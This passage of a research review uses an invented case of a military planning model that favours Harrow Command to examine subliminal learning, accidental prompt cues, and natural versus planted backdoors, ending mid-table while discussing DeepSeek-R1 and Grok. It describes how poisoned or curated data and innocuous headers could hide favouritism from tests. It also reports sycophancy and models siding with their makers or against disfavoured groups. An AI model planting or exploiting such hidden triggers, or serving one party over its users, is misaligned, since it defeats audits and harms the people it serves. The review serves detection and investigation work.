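The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model with no training on text about the German-speaking chatbot learned to write more positive reviews, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. A second model had been fine-tuned earlier on descriptions of that chatbot. After 500 training steps, it answered in German 88 percent of the time, and its reward reached 9.16. It then tended to use German even when the prompt named other chatbots.

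A fact the model learned in one stage of training had determined which way of earning reward it found in the next. By analogy, a model that had read that Harrow's officers did the grading might discover sooner that favouring Harrow earned reward. But the researchers had added the German bonus on purpose, and a habit of answering in German is far simpler than a disposition to serve someone.

A related proxy is agreement with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. If every user in training comes from Harrow, agreeing with the user and agreeing with Harrow earn the same reward. The difference appears when officers from other commands use the model. A sycophantic model will side with Calder's officer when that officer asks, but a model loyal to Harrow will not.

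### When a model knows who made it

A model might also favour a party because it has learned that the party made it, or that it speaks for the party. Berglund and colleagues explain the kind of self-knowledge this requires with an analogy. A man with amnesia reads that the actor Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he will not look for the medicine until he realizes that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model can learn a company's views, and learn that the company has an assistant, without learning that it is that assistant.

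On this route, the model learns who made it, learns what the maker wants, and treats those wishes as its own. The first step is ordinary, because developers reward models for accurate statements about themselves. The second is easy if pretraining included many texts about the maker. There is little evidence for the third. In the chatbot experiment, some models combined a fact about a company with a fact about its product and acted on both. However, the models were asked how the company's AI would answer, so they had already been given a role to play. The training data also described the behaviour explicitly, and the models did not have to adopt anyone's opinions.

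The third step seems possible, because pretraining text gives a model many loyal employees and servants to imitate, and "serve my maker" is a simple rule for a model that already has an idea of who its maker is. But much of the same text is about people who know what their employer wants and disagree. Developers can also train a model to describe the company's position while remaining impartial. Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company, may be a real case. It looked up Musk's views before answering, but the cause is disputed.

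The model's maker in the Harrow case, the joint headquarters, has no reason to prefer one command, but the wording of the records could still lead the model to favour Harrow. If Harrow's planners wrote the assessments and used "we" for their own command, fine-tuning trains the model to answer as one of them. It might then keep writing as a member of Harrow when it ranks requests from everyone. If so, telling it in the system prompt that it is Calder's planning assistant should weaken or reverse the favouritism. This explanation relies on the same kind of role inference that may underlie emergent misalignment, but no experiment has tested it with a military command or any other employer.

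### Inheritance through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass a preference to a student model, even through text that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. Askin and colleagues later found that misalignment can pass to a student trained on a teacher's harmless-looking answers.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it from animals to people. They gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it that it loved a certain animal, actor or politician. They then had it continue sequences of random numbers, generated 30,000 answers and discarded any that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. From the rest they kept 10,000, and used them to fine-tune a student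 that started from the same base model as the teacher but never saw the system prompt. A control student received numbers from a teacher with no such prompt.

The researchers then asked both students about their favourites. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, while the student whose teacher favoured Trump named him in about 78 percent. Politicians produced a stronger effect than animals on average. Students trained on chess moves instead of numbers also picked up preferences, though usually weaker ones. Results varied widely. Some animals became less popular with students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and Ministral-8B, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect. Subliminal learning is therefore possible, but it may not happen with a given model.

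An inspector would be unlikely to spot the preference in the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured pandas from those generated by a control. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the student and teacher having started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument shows why this matters. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let J be a table of how much each of the model's outputs on the training prompts changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference, one training step moves its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step and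 Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step points in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The student moves at least partly in the direction of Δ whenever the teacher's outputs have changed, even if the outputs are only numbers. A student that started from different weights has a different J, so the same step might not bring it closer to the teacher's preference.

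The argument covers small changes and does not prove that a shared start is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether it is, using small models and animal preferences. They counted the students that were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and measured the typical increase in probability among those students.

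| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect appeared in mismatched pairs too often to be chance, but it was usually small. A shared base model is therefore important for strong transfer through numbers, but not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues cite two other teams that passed preferences between model families using ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

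They also found that number frequencies alone can sometimes transmit the preference. Random sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number preserved between 40 and 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models and between 5 and 36 percent in OLMo models. Researchers also disagree about the role of the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. But Tang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a Pythia model while adjusting all the weights.

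The model in the Harrow case could plausibly have inherited its preference by accident. Suppose Harrow's planners drafted their assessments with an assistant that was openly instructed to put Harrow's needs first, which would be reasonable for a tool that only Harrow used. Headquarters later collects the assessments, removes every mention of Harrow and fine-tunes the same base model on them. This closely resembles the experiments, in which a teacher was prompted to have a preference and a student from the same base was trained on its filtered text. The resulting model might favour Harrow although nobody wanted a joint planning tool to do so. No one has yet tested whether a preference that shows up in answers about favourites also affects how a model allocates aircraft.

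Removing text written by the biased assistant would not completely prevent the preference from being passed on this way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing examples instead of generating new ones. It keeps examples that are unusually probable under a model with the preference, compared with the same model without it. If headquarters had asked Harrow's assistant to choose the best 6,000 records from a larger archive written entirely by people, its choices might have passed on the preference.

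Real training pipelines can pass on traits in a similar way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy spread from teacher models through preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. Some references to agreement remained in the data, so this is a less strict test than the number experiments, but it is closer to ordinary practice.

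The experiments on favourites started with a teacher that had deliberately been given its preference. They show how a loyalty could spread, but not how the first model could acquire one by accident. If a saboteur had tampered with the assistant that wrote Harrow's assessments, the next model's loyalty would have begun with an attack, even though the staff who trained that model were innocent.

### How close the experiments come to a named beneficiary

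The results for politicians are the most direct evidence that harmless-looking data can make a model favour a named person. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a related method, phantom transfer, in which the teacher preferred an entity such as the United Kingdom. But these researchers were trying to pass on the preference, so their results are little help in estimating how often this would happen by accident.

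*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists an effect that comes closer to an accident, a "pro-Israel slant", and credits the finding to an earlier study of narrow datasets such as lists of birds and cities. The paper does not give the size of the slant. This is the closest reported case of innocuous-looking data leading a model to favour a named state, and it too came from researchers who were looking for strange generalization. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on ordinary working records, chosen for an ordinary purpose, and produced one that favoured a named commander, military unit or company.

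Ye and colleagues searched automatically for datasets that would produce eight chosen behaviours while looking like ordinary training data, including support for the Trisolarans, the alien side in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Each dataset had about 150 questions and answers. From 9,119 candidates, the team kept 6,575 that raised the chosen behaviour above its normal rate, and found successful datasets for all eight. So a model can learn to favour a faction from data that show no obvious sign of it. But many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team trained the model again on the same data.

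The team also asked machine learning researchers to read 64 of the datasets and predict what each would do. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A headquarters should therefore not treat a failure to foresee favouritism as evidence that the person who chose the records was careless or dishonest. However, a saboteur could use the same search method to find records that look innocent but cause favouritism. Ye and colleagues found many datasets with unexpected effects and conclude that they are more than rare coincidences, but the search did not measure how often staff choosing records for convenience would pick one by accident.

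## How harmless data can produce behaviour that appears only on a cue

Suppose the Harrow model ranks requests fairly until a particular line of text appears in the prompt, and then favours Harrow. A saboteur could have planted this behaviour so that it stays hidden during tests and switches on when he needs it. But ordinary training can also tie a behaviour to a cue, meaning a word, name or setting in the prompt that switches it on, so the pattern alone doesn't prove tampering. Researchers have found accidental cues in language models and, earlier, in image classifiers.

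### A cue that nobody planted

In a 2026 experiment posted on LessWrong, a researcher fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 samples of helpful conversation. The researcher wanted a well-behaved control for a study of misaligned models, but the fine-tuned model gave some harmful answers. It gave more of them when its system prompt contained the sentence "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud."

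When a user supplies no system prompt, Qwen's software inserts a default one that begins with that sentence. So, without anyone choosing it as a cue, the sentence appeared in all 10,000 training examples and in the tests that the researcher had taken for a neutral baseline.

The researcher then asked 26 questions repeatedly, with and without the sentence, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers and discard incoherent ones. The percentages below are averages over the 26 questions.

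| Model | Answers per condition | Misaligned with the sentence | Misaligned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 650 | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, first run | 1,300 | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, second run | 650 | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Fine-tuned, third run | 650 | 5.36% | 1.68% |

The first run produced 46 misaligned answers with the sentence and 24 without it. If all the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But answers to the same question tend to be misaligned together, and three questions accounted for 47 percent of the gap. The eight standard questions from the emergent misalignment studies showed almost no gap (0.04 percentage points). Nearly all of the overall gap came from 18 questions the researcher had written, such as whether to follow a link in an urgent email from a bank.

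On the other hand, the gap appeared in all three training runs. In the first run, it stayed at or above 2.4 points whichever single question was left out. The sentence also made the fine-tuned model less coherent, and the grader discarded 216 of its 1,300 answers with the sentence and 43 without it. The grader discarded none of the original model's answers in either condition. So there is good evidence that fine-tuning made this model sensitive to the sentence, but weaker evidence that the sentence makes it more harmful. Another team should repeat the test with questions fixed in advance.

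The cue could also have arisen without an attacker because the training data was not entirely harmless, or because fine-tuning weakened some of Qwen's safety training. The conversations came from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4.1 had rewritten only the last answer in each, and an audit had judged about 6 percent of the dataset's preferred answers not harmless. As for fine-tuning, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported a loss of safety in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 after training on two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the loss was much smaller when a model trained on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that unfamiliar content causes most of it.

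### How a constant becomes a cue

It may seem odd that a sentence present in every example could become a cue, since the model never saw a contrast between examples with it and examples without it. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let the strength of some learned habit be

b + cx

where b is a general tendency, c is a tendency tied to a certain phrase, and x is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the training examples call for a total strength of 1, and all of them contain the phrase. Then x is always 1, and the loss depends only on the sum b + c. If both start at zero, training raises them at the same rate until each reaches 0.5. The finished model shows the habit at full strength when the phrase is present and at half strength when it is absent.

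In a real model the split may be uneven, because some features of a prompt affect the weights more than others. But the Qwen experiment shows the same pattern, with some misconduct in general and more when the constant sentence is present. Anything else that all the examples share could have the same effect, including a layout, a greeting or the conversation markers central to the Piggyback Hypothesis. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) similarly found that models fine-tuned on benign data were much less safe on prompts laid out like the training examples than on prompts laid out differently.

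Adding ordinary examples that lack the phrase and do not show the habit introduces a second requirement, b = 0. The original examples still require b + c = 1. Training can satisfy both by moving towards b = 0 and c = 1. The habit then disappears from prompts without the phrase but keeps its full strength in prompts with it, so the good data has made a partial cue look like a switch.

### When good data hides the misconduct

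*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments in which models were misaligned only when a prompt contained cues from the training data. In one experiment, the researchers mixed the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment study with ordinary helpful conversation, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the mixture. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a Python template, the rate was 25 percent. With the same prompt and only 20 percent insecure code, it was 22.3 percent.

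The researchers detected the effect with as little as 5 percent insecure code. Wang and colleagues had needed 75 percent, but they diluted the code with different material, so the figures are not directly comparable. Five percent of Harrow's 6,000 records is 300, so even a few hundred unusual entries could have a detectable effect if the tests include the right cue.

The topic of a conversation can also act as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20 percent of the recipes were for fish dishes, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, and these were not limited to cooking. The fine-tuned model also did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness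 that did not mention the sea.

Further training on good data left less misalignment. After 10,000 samples of helpful conversation, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the Python template, about ten times its rate without it. A short test would not reliably catch behaviour this rare. Dubiński and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic on a more realistic training process, in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained when the model carried out tasks as an agent.

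In the control, users openly asked for insecure code for purposes such as teaching, and the original tests found no broad misconduct. The same team re-examined it by giving GPT-4.1 the standard questions with added wording about preparing material for a class. Across seven training runs, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the added wording. The classroom wording seems to have become a cue because some version of it accompanied the flawed code throughout training. If the model had simply learned that the assistant's motives were harmless, this wording should not have led to misaligned answers. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3 percent), so it may depend on the model.

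Developers sometimes create such cues while trying to prevent misconduct. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, then remove it when the model goes into use. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The added instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The finished GPT-4.1 models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time when given this instruction, and almost never without it. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought out the persona in many answers. So did telling them to be funny when roleplaying, although the rate under that prompt ranged from 0 to 90 percent between training runs.

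In these experiments, the researchers put harmful or odd material into small fine-tuning datasets. The results show how an unplanned cue can come to control a behaviour, but not how often ordinary data teaches a model behaviour worth hiding. Dubiński and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor "learned incidentally from training data". *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) provides evidence closer to ordinary practice. Its automated search found many cases in leading commercial models of behaviour that had spread to unsuitable contexts.

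### Natural backdoors in classifiers

Researchers encountered the same difficulty earlier with classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by pasting a small pattern onto some training pictures and changing their labels to one the attacker chooses. The trained model then gives that label to any picture with the pattern. A natural backdoor works the same way but arises from clean data and ordinary training.

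Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found at least one natural backdoor in each, 315 in total. In one image model, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture caused 94 percent of 50,000 test images to be classified in a single wrong category. The planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6 percent. Text classifiers had natural backdoors too. Adding the word "tomatoes" to favourable film reviews made one model classify 90 percent of them as unfavourable. Tao and colleagues attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data.

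Researchers found most of these triggers only by searching for them with access to the models. An ordinary user would rarely come across the exact patch. But investigators who suspect sabotage search in much the same way, so they should expect to find triggers in models that no one sabotaged as well.

This caused many false alarms in TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to detect hidden backdoors. Competing teams built detectors and ran them on a mixture of clean and poisoned models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nine of twelve rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models. A wider search can produce many more false alarms. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one scanner wrongly flagged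 more than 400 of 552 clean models when allowed to look for large triggers.

Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. It may learn that schools have football pitches and military bases usually don't. It may then misclassify a base with a pitch as a school, and an enemy who discovers this could build a pitch to hide a base. The enemy would be exploiting the model deliberately, although nobody had tampered with its training.

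### Why a trigger can be indistinguishable from a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that these false alarms reflect a limit on what any detector can do. They define a backdoor attack as one that makes the model respond to the trigger while leaving its performance on clean inputs almost unchanged. But a model learns to respond to a trigger the same way it learns any useful feature, by learning that something in the training inputs predicts the label.

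They demonstrated this by pasting realistic hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every altered picture still showed a cat and kept its correct label. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to classify it as a cat. In some cases, the attacker doesn't need to alter the data. ImageNet models already respond to a tennis ball in this way, and an earlier study found that antlers make another classifier predict deer.

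If a second photographer's cats really did wear hats and the two collections were identical, no method that examined only the data could tell which was poisoned. A detector must also assume something about what clean data looks like or what attackers do. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four such assumptions in existing defences and a way each can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples produce clearly different activations inside the network | An attacker who knows the defence can design examples that blend in |
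| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | The attacker can use a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Carefully made examples with correct labels can escape this test |
| The features a model really needs appear in more examples than an attacker could alter | In real data, many useful features are rare |

They propose a fifth assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples that have a certain feature, after training on a set with exactly k such examples. The strength of the feature is

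s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the result. An effective trigger should be strong, because the model ignores it when k is zero and obeys it after training on a fairly small number of poisoned examples.

The team tested this on eight attacks against a small image classifier, training 100,000 models for each. The assumption held in all but one, where the attacker had poisoned so many examples that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero until the team used smaller training sets. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the attacks largely ineffective. For the first attack, it raised accuracy on pictures containing the trigger from 20 to 85 percent.

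A method that finds the strongest feature does not establish that anyone planted it. Khaddaj and colleagues accept that an innocent feature could be stronger than the trigger, and argue that a defence would then have no reason to flag the trigger first. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to make a model safe, but it doesn't help an investigator decide whether to accuse someone.

### What later work has answered

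In the most direct reply, from TrojAI, Reese and colleagues searched traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that would change the model's answer. Excluding cases where the search rediscovered a planted trigger, no patch worked on more than 80 percent of images, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. They conclude that natural and planted triggers differ in kind.

That conclusion is hard to extend beyond those models. Tao and colleagues found a natural patch that worked on 94 percent of images, and another natural trigger that made a model classify every cat as a bird. The inoculated language models also responded almost every time to an instruction that nobody had meant as a trigger. Investigators can therefore treat a very reliable cue as evidence of tampering only if they know how reliable natural cues are in similar models.

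Liu and colleagues had already shown that natural triggers can often be distinguished from planted ones if clean samples from every category are available. Their method compares the features that make up a suspected trigger with those that normally separate the two categories involved. If they largely match, it classifies the trigger as natural, like a patch showing the beak of one bird species that makes the model misidentify another. The method removed 78 to 100 percent of one scanner's false alarms, but missed up to 30 percent more of the planted backdoors. It would probably classify the hats on the cats as natural only if the clean samples also contained cats in hats.

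Language models are even harder to check for natural backdoors, because they have no fixed list of categories to compare and an enormous number of possible prompts. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural backdoors in them. Looking inside the model may not distinguish natural backdoors from planted ones. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study which found that triggers planted to make a model switch languages largely used the parts of the network that already handled the output language.

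Later work has narrowed the argument for some model families where researchers know what a clean model looks like, but has not refuted it. The argument also does not rule out evidence about how a cue got into the data.

### Harrow's message header

In the invented case, every record from Harrow Command begins with the same message header, which names the command and its planning office, so the header was constant throughout fine-tuning, like the sentence about Qwen. If most records gave their requests high priority, the model may have learned to rank requests high in general and even higher when the header is present. At headquarters, only Harrow's requests carry the header, so the model could favour them there.

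An investigator could copy the header onto a request from Calder Command and see that request move up the ranking, then delete the header from a Harrow request and see that one fall. This would show that the header is a cue, but not that anyone planted it.

Headquarters could make an accident look more like sabotage by trying to repair it. Suppose the staff notice that the model ranks too many requests high, and add several thousand records from other commands, which have a fair mix of priorities and lack Harrow's header. As in the calculation with b and c, the general tendency to rank requests high would fade, but the part tied to the header could remain. The model would then seem impartial in every test without the header and favour Harrow whenever the header appeared.

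A saboteur could produce the same behaviour by raising the priorities in a few hundred of Harrow's records. The header would suit him well because it belongs in the files, and Harrow's officers would trigger the behaviour without needing to know a password. A cue with an innocent origin may therefore still have been exploited. A string that had no administrative purpose and appeared only in records with altered priorities would be much harder to explain as an accident.

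Before drawing that conclusion, investigators need to see the text exactly as the training program received it, because software may have added strings that are missing from the saved files. In the Hitler experiment, prompts that had never appeared in training also brought out the persona, so a strange phrase that makes the model favour Harrow may only resemble something ordinary in the records. The same possibility complicates the dispute over DeepSeek-R1's cue words.

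## DeepSeek-R1 and Grok: partisan conduct with disputed causes

In 2025, outsiders found two commercial models that seemed to take sides. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, seemed to write less secure code for groups that the Chinese government dislikes. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before stating an opinion. Outsiders could test both models but could not see how the companies had trained them. An investigator would be in the same position if the supplier of a suspect model did not cooperate.

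### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether irrelevant political details affect the quality of code. The US security company ran the published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as database access and cryptography, and varied only the system prompt. The plain prompt read "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The other 120 versions added a setting ("for a financial institution"), a political reference ("based in Tibet", "run by Uyghurs"), or both. The researchers sent each task with each version five times, for 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers as a check,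 and judged against those scores, the scoring model was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added context, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent. The relative increase is 43 percent, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

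The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused to provide it. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, and CrowdStrike tested the model's weights alone, so the refusals must come from training. The evidence that the model wrote flawed code, whether deliberately or by accident, is much weaker.

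### How strong the Tibet result is

Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of its random error, is

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375

The gap of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3 percent of the time. CrowdStrike had 120 altered prompts to compare with the plain one, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be if Tibet had been the only test. At the usual 5 percent level, about six of the 120 would look significant even if none had any effect, and about three of those would show worse code. A strict correction for 120 comparisons requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, which here means a rate near 33 percent.

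The five answers to each task are not independent, which weakens the result, but both prompts used the same 50 tasks, which cancels some of the noise. We would need the results for each task to know which effect is larger.

Another difficulty is that the Tibet prompt adds both a place and an industrial control system to the plain one. A matched control would keep the control system and remove only Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 Washington Post report on the same research that seems to give the flaw rate for such a control. DeepSeek's code for industrial control systems had flaws in 22.8 percent of cases, rising to 42.1 percent when the Islamic State was to run them.

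| Comparison | Rates | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet, against the plain prompt | 27.2% and 19% | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Control system in Tibet, against a control system | 27.2% and 22.8% | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Control system run by Islamic State, against a control system | 42.1% and 22.8% | 19.3 | about 3.4 |

If the September and November figures come from the same run, Tibet itself added only 4.4 points, a gap that chance would often produce. The Islamic State result is much harder to dismiss as chance. It probably rests on fewer than 250 answers, since no whole number out of 250 gives 42.1 percent. The Post reported that DeepSeek refused 61 percent of requests for that group, so the last row of the table assumes 98 answers. The refusals could also have skewed the result, because the tasks DeepSeek agreed to do for Islamic State may have been harder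 to code securely than the ones it refused.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it gave a rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. He assumed the missing rates were less bad. CrowdStrike says several variants differed significantly from the baseline, but it does not publish a full table of results or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

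It probably has the data to answer him. Its published list contains 13 named organizations, 12 more general settings and nine political references, with "none" counted as both a setting and a reference. If it tested each organization alone and paired every setting with every reference, that makes 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 versions, the number reported. Each political reference would then have appeared in 3,000 answers. Comparing all the Tibet prompts with the same prompts without Tibet would give a standard error of about one percentage point, so a true average gap of three or four points would be easy to see.

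### A failed replication

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Gerson Kroiz reports that he and a colleague tried and failed to reproduce the effect. They ran 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and with a control, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference in the grades, or when they instead asked the judge a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw. They also saw none on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, which checks for flaws with fixed rules instead of a language model. DeepSeek-R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally for an invented firm devoted to promoting Falun Gong, and began to refuse only when they added that the firm was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

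Kroiz warns that the failure may be due to his own approach. CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and neither he nor his colleague had a background in security. The first test was also small, with 100 answers per condition. At that size, a true rise from 19 to 27.2 percent would be 1.4 standard errors, so a test at the 5 percent level would miss it about seven times in ten.

A reader of the post then noticed that the judge had marked about 85 percent of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate. The reader looked through the answers and agreed that the code was insecure, so the tasks may have been harder to do safely than CrowdStrike's.

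Another study, *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), found a rate of 1.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. It gave seven models nine coding tasks and checked the results with two programs that scan code for known kinds of flaw. DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43 percent of the prompts. The scanners also missed many flaws. In categories where they had found nothing, two reviewers checked 90 programs from all the models by hand and judged 24 of them vulnerable. Rates of 1.8, 19 and 85 percent for the same model mean that the choice of tasks and judge affects the rate far more than any political trigger yet reported. Comparing two rates is useful only if both were measured by the same procedure.

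*SecDrift* also tested whether describing a non-political industrial setting affects the code. Across the six models that produced code, the scanners flagged 14.0 percent of programs written for plain prompts and 11.4 percent of those written for prompts that described a setting such as a nuclear plant or a hospital, a difference well within chance. So an industrial setting does not generally make code worse, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote too little code to show whether this holds for that model.

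### From flawed code to a government plot

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose may have taught the model to connect words such as "Uyghurs" with bad qualities. The model would then "behave negatively" in response to those words, in this case by writing worse code. CrowdStrike offers this as a possible instance of emergent misalignment. The label fits loosely, since the study measured only one kind of harm, tied to particular names. Under this explanation, DeepSeek would have deliberately trained its model politically, and only the flaws in the code would be accidental.

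According to Uren, the Republican congressman Darin LaHood told Politico that the November report showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against US national security. But months before the report, his office had published a letter that used almost the same sentence in urging state governors to ban DeepSeek from government devices. He therefore already held this view before the report came out, and the report does not test it.

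FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, argues that the vulnerabilities appeared only after the model had finished reasoning, and that this points to inherent bias rather than poor training data. But CrowdStrike reported that sequence only for refusals, where the model planned an answer and then withheld it, and not for the flawed code. Even if the flaws had appeared only after the reasoning, that would not show whether anyone intended them.

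The Post's report, as Slashdot quotes it, gives three possible explanations: sabotage under government direction, training data that contains poor or tampered code from regions such as Tibet, and the model inferring on its own that rebels should get bad code. CrowdStrike's own explanation is close to the third. A commenter on the Slashdot page said that any irrelevant detail might distract a reasoning model, such as a mention of Falun Gong or of the crew of a Monty Python film. These explanations lead to different predictions.

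| Explanation | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of Beijing's opponents | Code gets worse for those opponents but not for groups that only other governments condemn |
| Learned hostility to certain names | Code gets worse for any group that the training text condemns, including groups Beijing ignores |
| Poor regional code in the training data | Code gets worse for places with few programmers, even if they are politically uncontroversial |
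| Distraction | Code gets worse after any odd detail |

CrowdStrike's list is weak evidence for separating the possible causes. The United States is the only uncontroversial place on it, so we cannot use it to tell hostility to Tibet from a lack of good Tibetan code. The Islamic State figure fits learned hostility better than partisan sabotage, because nearly every government condemns that group. Sabotage is still possible, since China's government also condemns it. Western models refused to work for Islamic State at all, so they provide no comparison.

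Outsiders could settle much of this, because anyone can download the weights. They would need to fix the tasks and the judge in advance, add the missing controls, and publish the result for every prompt. They could also test a smaller version of the model, which DeepSeek made by training Llama, from the US company Meta, on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike found that this version often showed "even more extreme biases". Running the original Llama on the same prompts would show whether training on DeepSeek's answers had introduced them. To find out whether anyone intended the flaws, investigators would still need DeepSeek's training data, its instructions to the people who graded answers, and any government directives about them. DeepSeek had not replied to the Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

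### Why a national pattern does not reveal its cause

A lean towards Beijing across many Chinese models does not by itself prove state direction. Two studies from 2026 compare models from different countries and find such a pattern, but neither can establish its cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models to help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, such as organizing a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and the three versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

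| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
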